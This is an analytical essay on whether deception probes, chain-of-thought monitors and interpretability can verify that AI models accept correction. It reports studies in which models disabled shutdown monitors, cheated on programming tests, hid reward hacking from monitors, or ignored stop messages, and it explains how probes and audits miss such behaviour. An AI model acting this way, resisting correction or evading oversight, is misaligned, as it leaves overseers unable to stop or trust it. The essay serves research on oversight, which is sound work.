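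Probes that succeed at detecting models told to lie may even be more likely to miss habitual misbehaviour. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions used to train a probe explained 70.6% of the variation in its performance. They conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive rather than any particular deceptive content. If that is right, the probes have nothing to detect in an agent that acts out of habit, without that intention. A single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when the researchers matched probes to types of deception in hindsight.

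Natarajan and colleagues therefore recommend that developers decide which threats worry them and build a probe for each. This is sensible for known threats, but training a probe for habitual resistance would require examples of the habit, and a developer who had those could probably train the habit away without a probe.

Ordinary training can also disable a working probe, even when no model has tried to defeat it. Jayabahu describes a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which four models went through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Nothing in the training rewarded them for escaping the probe, yet its average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376. The results varied widely between models, and Jayabahu does not claim that his explanation covers these results.

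Even a probe with a good AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If 10 actions in 10,000 are deceptive, it will raise about 100 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones. Someone then has to investigate each alarm to decide whether the action was deceptive.

### Uncertain labels

Researchers face the same decision when they test a detector. A proper test needs examples that everyone can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest. Smith and colleagues, including Bilal Chughtai, who had also worked on the Apollo probes, argue that researchers currently lack such examples. Whether an example is strategic depends on what the model believes and wants. Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants (food, safety, a mate) and infer its beliefs from its actions, but with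 a language model they often have to guess at both.

Role-play is a major reason it is hard to tell whether a model is trying to deceive. In MASK, a well-known test of honesty, one prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who guards a facility beneath the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller scene, including ramrod posture and racing adrenaline, and assured the president that everything was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been writing a lying character, as a novelist would, without trying to deceive anyone.

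A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would have left out the explanation.

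Labels like these could lead researchers to choose the wrong detector. If half the "deceptive" examples in a test are really role-play, the formula for mixed labels gives a perfect detector of strategic deception a score of only 0.75. A cruder detector that responds to anything resembling a lie could score 1.

The same uncertainty affects the claim by Smith and colleagues that a perfect detector of strategic deception might miss reflexes. Their extreme example is a model that is only an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies might deceive people, but nothing inside the table would distinguish them from the rest. Real models are not like this, and refusal turned out to have a shared core across many subjects, so learned deception might have one too. To test for one, researchers would need examples they could confidently call reflexes, and it is hard to agree on whether even the sleeper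 agent, which was built deliberately, is an example.

The programming experiment gives some reason to doubt the view of Smith and colleagues that developers can measure reflexes from outside and train them away. Students with ten minutes and a working copy of the program missed nearly half of the faulty programs. The benchmark's full test set caught them, so outside measurement was possible, but only because other people had already written dozens of tests for each problem. Much of the work developers now give AI agents has no such tests.

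### When nothing hostile is written

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought avoids some of these difficulties, because a written plan to deceive more or less labels the behaviour as deceptive. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) summarises experiments by Baker and colleagues, who found that such monitoring effectively caught models that exploited faults in their reward. But when the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, the models learned to exploit the faults without writing down what they were doing.

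Such training could turn a task-driven agent into one that looks habitual on paper. Suppose that half of the agents that ignore a stop message do so because of a plan, and that planners write the plan down 90% of the time. If an agent has ignored the message and written nothing suspicious, the chance that it had a plan is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%$$

If training has taught models that plan their misbehaviour to mention the plan only 20% of the time, a chain of thought that mentions no plan leaves a 44% chance that the model had one. An innocent-looking chain of thought is good evidence that the misbehaviour was a habit only if developers know that nothing in training discouraged the model from writing incriminating things.

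Smith and colleagues see a related problem in using a model's written reasoning to label examples for other detectors. If a model deceives without writing down any deceptive reasoning, the example would be labelled honest. A probe trained on those labels might respond only to the language of scheming, and testing would not reveal this because every example labelled deceptive would contain such language. They accept that the approach is sound for current models, but expect it to become less reliable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

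Analysing a model's internals can supplement the written record, but in Anthropic's investigation of the attacks by its Claude models, this was less informative than restarting a model with altered evidence. Internal analysis gave clearer results for the model trained to cheat on programming tasks, but that model had first been trained on documents describing the cheating.

A monitor can also compare what people told an agent to do with what it did, without considering its motives. The habitual agent's log contains a message to stop followed by a command to open the next file, and the mismatch is plain even if the only reasoning in the chain of thought is that the next file is due. This check would catch all three report-writing agents but not the programming model, whose log would show a request for a program, a finished program and an evaluator's approval.

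## Can a definition of corrigibility by internal reasoning give interpretability something to search for?

A log can show that an agent ignored a stop message, but only afterwards. Overseers would like to know before they deploy a model whether it will accept correction. Researchers could use interpretability to find out, provided that corrigibility corresponds to something they can look for inside the model. That depends on how they define corrigibility.

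### What behaviour and incentives leave out

The simplest definitions describe only what an agent does. Thorstad's first requirement is that the agent shut down on request in specified circumstances, which an observer can check without knowing anything about the agent's internals. Most definitions also include requirements that aren't about behaviour. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates the conditions from Soares and colleagues so that the agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button and must have no incentive to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

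There is a good reason for the addition. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) describe an AI that is equally likely to share a person's preferences or oppose them, and the person can't tell which. The AI gains 10 points if the person leaves it on and loses 10 if the person shuts it down. It also gains 1 point for acting on its own preferences and loses 1 for acting against them. Suppose the person shuts down any AI that doesn't help. An AI that opposes the person scores 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by not helping, so it helps. The two kinds of AI therefore behave identically as long as the person can shut them down. Ward and colleagues conclude that the AI has an incentive to deceive the person, and their definition of that incentive doesn't mention the AI's beliefs or intentions.

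Hudson, too, defines corrigibility by incentive. A goal is corrigible if the actions that serve it best would always stay the same if it were guaranteed to survive updates sent through designated channels. The test is whether the agent should act differently if corrections still arrived but had no effect. The agent in the earlier route example fails because it takes the detour that disables the stop button, but would do better on the direct route if stops had no effect.

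Hudson's remedy is to give the agent a free option to refuse any stop, and then to reward each choice as though the agent had refused, with a small bonus δ for accepting:

$$R(\text{action},\text{response}) = Q(\text{action},\text{refuse}) + \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if the response is to accept}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *Q* is the score that the original goal would lead the agent to expect. In the route example, this gives:

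| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse stops | 6 | 6 |
| Direct route, accept stops | 2 | 6 + δ |
| Detour, refuse stops | 4 | 4 |
| Detour, accept stops | 4 | 4 + δ |

The agent's best choice is now to take the direct route and accept any stop. It receives its reward as soon as it chooses, before it acts, so it gains nothing by surviving to collect more.

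Hudson also tried this on three language models by changing only their instructions. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs, compared with 1% when the instructions contained the transformed goal. They still cheated about 92% of the time, but this is consistent with corrigibility because a model can do the wrong thing and still allow people to stop it.

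However, an agent has incentives only relative to its goals, and the habitual agent may have no goal that bears on the stop message. Hudson expects that training on transformed rewards would probably produce corrigible behaviour even in a model that isn't well described as pursuing a goal, because accepting a correction always earns more reward than refusing it. That seems plausible for the corrections that occur in training. But an investigator who receives a finished model can't establish what it learned by examining the reward used to train it. Hudson also concedes that an AI could prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect.

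### Hubinger's case for inspection

In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues for defining corrigibility by what goes on inside the model. He argues that a claim about a mechanism can be verified by inspecting the model, without testing every input as a claim about behaviour would require.

If a situation varies in just 40 yes-or-no details, such as whether a file is open or whether the message comes from an administrator, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take about 35,000 years to test at one per second. Testing a sample helps estimate the average failure rate, but is much less useful for finding one rare combination that always causes a failure. Understanding the mechanism behind the behaviour can cover all the combinations at once, just as an engineer who understands how a lift's emergency brake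 grips the rails doesn't need to test it from every floor.

Hubinger wants a property that overseers can check while they train a model. He starts from two conditions proposed by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. The first is that developers should be happy with a model if its behaviour always has the property and it earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring the property shouldn't make a hard task much harder. Hubinger adds that it must be fairly easy for an overseer with AI assistance to verify the property, and for training to find models that have it.

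These conditions conflict in practice. A model that produces no output is easy to verify and easy to train, but earns no reward. A model that truly wants what is best for everyone would be safe, but nobody knows how to verify that. Hubinger therefore looks for the property that is easiest to train and verify among those that would make a capable model safe. He considers two candidates.

### A pointer and a barrier

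One candidate is a *pointer* to what people want. The model represents people's preferences, and its objective refers to that representation instead of containing a fixed goal. If the report-writing agent had such an objective and learned that the administrator wanted it to stop, stopping would become its goal.

Hubinger thinks this arrangement is unstable, because a pointer that is slightly off target gives the model a slightly wrong objective, which it may pursue very effectively. He therefore suggests, following Christiano, that the pointer should refer only to people's short-term preferences, which include preferences about how to modify the model. A model with a roughly correct pointer would learn that people want to improve the pointer, and would help them do it. Christiano calls this a "broad basin", since models that start anywhere near the right place should move towards it.

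For this to work, the model must be willing to revise its *prior* about what people want, meaning the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence. That seems odd, because an ideal reasoner revises its conclusions as evidence arrives but has no reason to replace its prior. Hubinger replies that this is quite ordinary, since someone who trusts a friend's judgement on a subject more than their own would gladly replace their assumptions with the friend's.

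His other candidate is *indifference*, in which the model has no preference about whether people modify it or switch it off. He pictures this as a barrier inside the model's planning. In training neural networks, a *stop gradient* is an instruction that prevents adjustments from passing through one part of a calculation. Similarly, an indifferent model could predict that a shutdown would leave its report unfinished, but when searching for better plans, it would not consider ways to change whether the shutdown happens.

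Barriers of this kind may be less strange than they sound. An agent that forecasts rain could make its forecast agree with the weather by changing either one, but it ordinarily changes only the forecast. Hubinger takes this as a sign that training could produce models with similar barriers.

The barrier also has to apply to whatever the model creates. The report-writing agent might never plan around its own shutdown but still write a helper program that restarts itself whenever it stops, because automatic restarts are useful after a crash. Hubinger suggests verifying that the model's search enforces the same barrier on every plan it produces. He would use the barrier mainly to make a model consider only the current question, so that it has nothing to gain by cooperating now and turning on people later. Another researcher, Abram Demski, was unconvinced that a short horizon limits a powerful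 system. A system that looked only one second ahead might still consume the world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second half.

Both candidates assume that the model searches for actions that serve an objective. Hubinger argues that this is likely for any competitive model, and the assumption fits the task-driven agent. It doesn't fit the habitual agent's response to a stop message, which involves no search that a barrier could block. That agent might have an accurate pointer to what the administrator wants and use it when choosing how to format the report, but still open the next file without consulting it.

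### Dai's objection

Hubinger used the term "act-based corrigibility" for the version with the pointer. Commenting on his post, Wei Dai asked whether the term just meant respecting people's short-term preferences, or some further property that an agent with such respect would probably have. Hubinger answered that he thought the term referred to something real, but he couldn't give a definition he would be happy with because he didn't think one existed yet.

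Dai thought this missed the point, because the term seemed to name a way of achieving corrigibility in the original sense rather than a kind of corrigibility. After a further conversation, it turned out that Hubinger had meant both the method and whatever property results if the method works. Dai found this usage confusing at first, but later reported that once he understood it, he had trouble remembering why.

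The ambiguity affects what investigators must do after finding a pointer to people's short-term preferences in a model. They have finished if that pointer is itself corrigibility, but if it is only a means of producing corrigibility, they still need evidence that this model, with this pointer, accepts correction. Demski considered a pointer to what people want to be alignment rather than corrigibility. He recalled that researchers had introduced the word "corrigibility" as a contrast to alignment because pointers are so easy to get wrong.

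Dai also asked for a definition of short-term preferences, a verifiable way for a model to learn only those, and a reason to think that serving them would be safe enough. People presumably want to stay in control, but they can be mistaken about whether they are. Someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument from their AI may have lost control without noticing. A model with a perfect pointer to what that person now wants would still pass an inspection of its internal reasoning.

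### What a searchable target needs

Hubinger's conditions are about choosing a property to train for. An investigator who wants to search a finished model for a property, or for a sign that the property is missing, needs something similar:

- The definition has to describe the property in terms of the model's internals, such as states and how they affect one another. "Respects the overseer" doesn't tell anyone where to look.
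- It has to cover the harmful cases. Models that would obstruct a correction should fail the check, whatever the cause.
- It has to produce few false alarms, or developers will stop acting on them.
- Somebody has to be able to carry out the check with tools that exist, in a reasonable time.

A natural definition to test against this list is that a corrigible model contains no reasoning against its overseer. Most work on detecting scheming in effect searches for such reasoning, and a post on Anthropic's alignment site describes in unusual detail what that search would involve. The post sketches a *safety case* (a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use) for a hypothetical model capable of sabotage.

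In the sketch, developers train feature dictionaries on every layer of the model and list human concepts related to sabotage. They pick out "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, and end any session in which one activates. If this happens more than a handful of times, they withdraw the model. To validate the features, they use three models deliberately trained to misbehave. In the sketch's hypothetical results, features of concern activated every time these models misbehaved, and switching off those features prevented the misbehaviour. The post concludes that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk.

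The description requirement is the one this approach comes closest to meeting, since a feature is a definite internal quantity. It would still need to recognise disguised reasoning, such as the plan in which the administrator appears only as a slow node. The check is harder. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises the question of how to find features of high concern in the first place. Automatic methods for describing a feature need examples of it activating, but by design these features almost never activate in ordinary use.

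Reporting a clean result also means claiming that something is absent. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that it seems extremely hard to prove rigorously that a model contains no circuits for deception, because an investigator can't easily tell an absent circuit from one they missed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards work that it can validate on today's models, as Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. That is a sensible choice for a research team, but proving that a circuit is absent requires something close to the complete understanding the team no longer aims for.

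False alarms are a smaller problem. If a detector looks for plans that affect what the model itself does next, it could avoid flagging a model that is only summarising a story about a robot disabling its off switch.

The definition's biggest weakness is that it misses some cases of resistance. The habitual agent ignores the stop message but still fully satisfies the definition, because it contains no reasoning against its overseer. Anthropic's sketch deliberately excludes such cases, counting harmful actions within an organisation as sabotage only if the AI performs them out of a desire to achieve some outcome.

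### What a clean result is worth

A calculation shows how much the gap in coverage costs. Suppose that 10% of models would resist correction, and that 60% of those have an adversarial representation, while the rest resist from habit. A detector finds 95% of the adversarial representations and wrongly flags 1% of the models that have none. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Out of 10,000 models:

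| | Models | Flagged | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist, with an adversarial representation | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| Resist, without one | 400 | 4 | 396 |
| Accept correction | 9,000 | 90 | 8,910 |
| Total | 10,000 | 664 | 9,336 |

A flag is very informative, because 574 of the 664 flagged models, or 86%, would resist. A clean result is much less so:

$$P(\text{resists} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{30+396}{9{,}336} \approx 4.6\%$$

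The detector has lowered the chance of resistance from 10% to 4.6%. If it detected every adversarial representation, the 30 models in the top row would move to the flagged column, and the chance would fall only to 4.3%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from models that resist oversight without adversarial representations.

The result depends mostly on how common habitual resistance is.

| Share of resistant models with an adversarial representation | Chance of resistance after a clean result, 95% detector | The same, with no misses |
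|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 8.3% | 8.2% |

Better detectors are well worth building if almost all resistance is adversarial, but even a perfect detector barely improves on the original 10% if most resistance is habitual. Measuring the adversarial share might therefore be more useful than raising the detector's accuracy from 95% to 99%.

### Is a habit just a fault?

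Defenders of the definition can reply that the habitual agent is faulty rather than incorrigible. A driver who refuses to brake and a car whose brakes have failed will both go through a red light, but only the driver has refused to stop. On this view, corrigibility concerns what a model is trying to do, so the definition is right to leave habits out.

The distinction is useful in practice because the two problems need different fixes. Smith and colleagues gave much the same reason for excluding reflexive deception from their detector's scope.

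But the 396 habitual models with clean results would still ignore stop messages if they were reclassified as corrigible models with a fault. Overseers who want to know whether a model will stop would also need to check for faults. Because nobody has described those faults in terms of internals, that check would have to test behaviour over a huge range of inputs, which is what Hubinger hoped to avoid. The reply is reasonable if "corrigible" describes motives, as long as nobody takes a certificate of corrigibility as a promise that the model will stop.

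### Defining intention by causal role

A more exact version of the same idea defines adversarial reasoning through intention, and defines intention in causal terms. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives an early version. In one of its examples, a submarine honestly reports the position of a minefield and misleads its partner only because of noise on the line. This isn't deception, because the submarine didn't send the report in order to mislead.

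The later definition by Ward and colleagues, introduced in the discussion of habits and plans, counts an outcome as intended if some other policy would be at least as good for the agent if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. It can apply to several outcomes together, because an agent can act for several reasons, none of them enough alone. In one of their examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the newsletter that comes with the donation, because guaranteeing it wouldn't change her choice.

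Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its model of the situation contains a causal path from its decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to something it values. For the task-driven agent, the path runs from skipping the script, through staying on, to a finished report. This gives interpretability researchers a much better description of what to search for than "reasoning against the overseer". They could look for internal states that represent each step and test whether altering one changes the next. Hubinger's barrier would stop the agent from planning along this path.

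However, the path is necessary but not sufficient for intention, since a cooperative agent could represent every step and still run the script. Investigators would also have to compare what the agent gains from each option, or they would flag every agent that understands its situation. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that examining a real system's own causal model is difficult. Their behavioural substitute avoids this, but they concede that any system that adapts to changes in its surroundings may count as having intentions under it.

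Under the definition, the habitual agent correctly counts as having no intention to avoid the shutdown, because nothing about the shutdown lies on the agent's path from the stop message to the next file. This is useful for making the term "adversarial" more precise, but it doesn't help an overseer find the habit. The definition separates intended effects from accidental ones and counts habitual resistance as accidental, so even a perfect detector of intention would miss the 4.3%.

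### Searching for what makes a model stop

Investigators could look for something that makes a model stop, instead of something that makes it resist. A corrigible model would then be one with a working mechanism that accepts correction and controls what the model does.

Thorstad describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to, although it would rather eat it. Thorstad explains this by distinguishing the dog's unconditional preference for eating the thing from a conditional one, presumably for dropping it once its owner has asked. A mechanism for accepting correction could work in the same way, without removing the model's interest in its task. An internal state would represent that an authorised correction had arrived and cause the model to stop when it would otherwise have continued.

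Investigators could test for this with the methods that Arditi and colleagues used on refusal. The model should stop if they switch on its internal state for "stop message" when no message has arrived, and carry on if they suppress that state when a message arrives. A habitual agent that registers the message but opens the next file anyway would fail the first test because that state doesn't make it stop, and investigators wouldn't need to know why it resists.

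The definition needs the words "governs what the model does" because a model could represent a correction perfectly and seldom obey it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that language models can similarly have near-perfect internal knowledge of a task but act on it only partially, and that current methods of intervening while a model runs can't reliably turn that knowledge into correct outputs.

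A mechanism may also work in every test and then lose to stronger pressures. In the earlier toy calculation, *n* small heuristics each added 0.4 to the log-odds that an agent would continue after a stop message. Suppose that a corrective mechanism subtracts 4:

$$L = -2 + 0.4n - 4$$

With ten heuristics active, the mechanism lowers the chance of continuing from 88% to 12%. With the mechanism still active, the chance rises to 50% with fifteen heuristics and 88% with twenty. The mechanism is only one contribution among many, so a long task with many reasons to continue can outweigh it. A *gate* would instead discard the other contributions. If it did so in 99% of cases, the chance of continuing would never exceed 1%, however many heuristics were active. The interruption policy that Orseau and Armstrong proposed is a gate of this kind, although it replaces the agent's usual policy from outside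 and is not learned by the agent.

To tell a gate from a vote, investigators would have to add pressures and see whether the mechanism keeps control. They can't try every pressure, so they would eventually have to show from the model's structure that nothing bypasses the gate. This again requires showing that something is absent, though the claim is narrower than the absence of all reasoning against the overseer. It covers only the routes by which the model could act after a correction, but a large network may have many of them.

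| Requirement | No reasoning against the overseer | A mechanism that accepts correction and governs action |
|---|---|---|
| Described in terms of internals | Partly, but the reasoning may be in disguise | Only in outline, as nobody has specified the states involved |
| Covers the harmful cases | Misses habits and unintended side effects | Includes habits, but misses side effects such as deleting an auditor's logs |
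| Few false alarms | May flag models that only read or write about evading oversight | May reject models that stop reliably for another reason, such as a reflex |
| Feasible check | Requires proving an absence anywhere in the model | Finding the mechanism looks feasible, but proving that nothing bypasses it may not be |

Suppose that a check for the mechanism passes 80% of the models that accept correction and wrongly passes 5% of those that resist, whatever the cause. These numbers are hypothetical, like the earlier ones. Of the 10,000 models, 7,200 that accept correction and 50 that resist would pass, so the chance that a model that passes is resistant would be about 0.7%. Even if the check wrongly passed about 34% of the resistant models, that chance would only match the original detector's 4.6%. But the check would also reject 1,800 models that accept correction, compared with 90 for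 the detector, and a developer who has spent months training one of them may be reluctant to discard it.

Those rejections would be easier to accept if developers trained for the mechanism from the start, as Hubinger's conditions suggest. Developers would then know roughly which states to look for, and a failed check would mean the training had not worked. They would also have to keep the check out of the training, as Anthropic's sketch does with its features of concern, or the model might learn to pass it without learning to stop.

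## How much harm could such resistance do, and would ordinary testing catch it?

Whether a developer should discard a model that fails an internal check depends partly on how much harm its resistance could do. There is an argument that habitual resistance can do only limited harm. An overseer who fails to stop an agent one way will try another, so the agent can keep defeating the overseer only if it tracks what the overseer knows and does. A habit doesn't track this, so it fails when circumstances change.

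The habitual agent ignores one kind of message. An administrator who notices can reword the message, revoke the agent's access to the files or cut the power, and the agent has not prepared for any of these. If its habits happened to defeat each method 20% of the time, independently, three methods would all fail 0.8% of the time and five would all fail 0.03%. A hostile agent, by contrast, might have copied itself to another computer before the administrator tried any of these methods.

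A model that deceives out of habit also doesn't hide the behavior from tests, so Smith and colleagues expect developers to be able to measure reflexive deception and train it away. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them. They accept that sycophancy can do real harm, perhaps by amplifying delusions in vulnerable people, but developers can see it in the model's responses.

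The argument implies a limit on how long habitual resistance can last, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. If it deletes 50 emails a minute and its owner needs ten minutes to find a way to stop it, it will delete 500 emails. The argument also doesn't cover the task-driven agent, which does track its overseer as far as its task requires.

### Selection can do the adapting

Training can adapt a habit even if the habit can't adapt on its own. In a post on what it calls the behavioural selection model, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, says we should expect AIs to have whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, counts influence through deployment among the consequences that matter. A habit gains that influence if it passes the tests before release, and usually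 only then.

Suppose early versions of a model have 100 habits of resistance, and the developer's tests reveal 90 of them. Each round of retraining removes 95% of the habits the tests reveal and none of the others. After one round, 4 or 5 visible habits remain alongside the 10 hidden ones. After two rounds, less than one visible habit remains on average, so the tests usually find nothing. Retraining has made the model better by removing about 90% of the habits, but nearly all the remaining habits are ones the tests can't detect. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test through a similar process.

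Selection can adapt a habit only to checks used during selection, not to methods the overseer invents after release. Developers can therefore keep much of the advantage claimed in the reassuring argument if they hold some checks back from training and change them often.

### What a thousand clean trials show

The hidden habits matter most if they appear only in situations that tests rarely include. Suppose an agent receives a stop message in 1,000 independent trials and stops every time. As with Gemini's perfect score on the maths test, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. For *n* clean trials, the same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of

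$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that passed this test could still fail up to 300 times a day at a company whose agents receive 100,000 stop messages daily, because the test only bounds the failure rate at 0.3%.

The bound also holds only for situations like those in the test. Suppose one stop message in 10,000 arrives while the agent is renaming a file, and the agent always ignores those messages. A test of 1,000 messages drawn at random from real use would have about a 90% chance of missing the problem. If the testers always send the message between steps, they will miss it however many trials they run.

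Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios repeated 20 times each, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the test has sampled only 50 cases. The upper bound is then about 6%.

Researchers can get more from each trial by estimating how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces a particular behaviour. The highest probabilities in a set of queries rise predictably as the set grows, which allowed the researchers to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. This helps with rare failures among familiar kinds of query, but presumably much less when the trigger belongs to a kind that nobody sampled.

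### Tests drawn from real conversations

Testers can cover more of the situations they would otherwise overlook by taking them from actual use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for four models in its GPT-5 series. OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies.

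In the study, GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers call this unplanned habit *calculator hacking*, and they found that their audit, a form of ordinary testing, would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new form of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. This is good evidence for the reassuring argument, but it comes from one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the audit after the fact.

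The researchers' worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Before the study, they had estimated that the lowest rate at which they could detect a new misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, its simulated rate would have been below that threshold, even though its real rate was more than ten times the threshold.

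The simulation was better at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among prohibited kinds of content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to fail.

Simulations can still miss very rare failures. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The main experiments also generated only one reply per conversation, so they can't show whether an agent would keep ignoring an overseer who tried several times to stop it.

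### Retraining only where someone measured

Finding a habit is useful only if retraining removes it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow harmful training can cause. They tried several ways of preventing or repairing it, then asked each model the standard test questions with and without cues that resembled the harmful training examples.

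| Training | Misaligned answers to standard questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or fishing |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | Below 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to format answers as code |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near zero | 0.41% when asked to format answers as code |
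| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentions preparing a class |

The third row is the closest to what a developer would do after finding misbehaviour in a model. Retraining nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they were about ten times as common when the prompt contained the cue. Even then the rate was only 0.41%, or roughly ten of the 2,400 answers that three models gave when asked eight questions 100 times each. Retraining had also greatly reduced misbehaviour under the cue. But a developer who tested only with the standard questions would be wrong to conclude that the problem had gone.

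Some of the cues worked through their wording rather than their meaning. One experiment used *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem permitted, so that the model is less likely to behave that way without the instruction. The training data led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler, and the added instruction told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler unless the instruction was present. But an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back, at substantial rates that varied widely between training runs.

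If habits of resistance work this way, an instruction to obey every stop message could conceivably trigger the habit it is meant to prevent. Nobody has shown this for resistance, and all of these experiments deliberately planted the misbehaviour in small training runs. Partial remedies also exist. In one experiment, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that mixing self-report examples into inoculated training also reduced how far misalignment spread to related prompts.

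### One habit in many copies

The administrator with five ways to stop an agent was dealing with only one agent, but companies run thousands of copies of the same model. Because the copies share weights, a cue that triggers a habit in one will tend to trigger it in all of them.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each ignore stop messages 1% of the time. If they fail independently, about ten will be out of control at any moment, which a small team can deal with individually. If a shared cue causes the failures, the average rate is the same, but usually no copies will fail, and 1% of the time all 1,000 will fail together. Shared causes also make backups less reliable. Two independent agents that can each halt a process would both fail 0.01% of the time, but two copies that fail on the same cue would both fail 1% of the time. Using a different company's model as the backup may help less than expected,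 since earlier research suggests that models' errors become more alike as the models get larger.

Copies of a model can also influence one another after release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that an AI's motivations at the start of deployment may not stay representative of its later ones, because new motivations can spread between copies through shared context. The post is about AIs that try to do well by whatever standard people can check, but shared notes could spread a habit too. If one agent records that it skipped a stop message and finished its report, others that read the note may do the same. Testing a single copy in a fresh session would not reveal this.

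### Wrong goal or hot mess?

It matters a great deal to an overseer whether failures are consistent or random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by having a model attempt each task many times and splitting its error into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same across attempts, and *variance* is the part that changes from one to the next:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

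Stop messages provide a simple example. Count an ignored message as an error of 1 and an obeyed one as 0. If an agent ignores messages with probability *p* in some situation, its squared bias there is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which add up to *p*. Two agents can both ignore 30% of messages and still be very different to deal with:

| | Ignores any message 30% of the time | Ignores every message in 30% of situations |
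|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Variance | 0.21 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 70% | 0% |
| Chance that five messages in a row all fail | 0.24% | 30% |

Repeating the message soon stops the first agent, but it never stops the second in the situations where it fails.

Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was also true between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but sometimes less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

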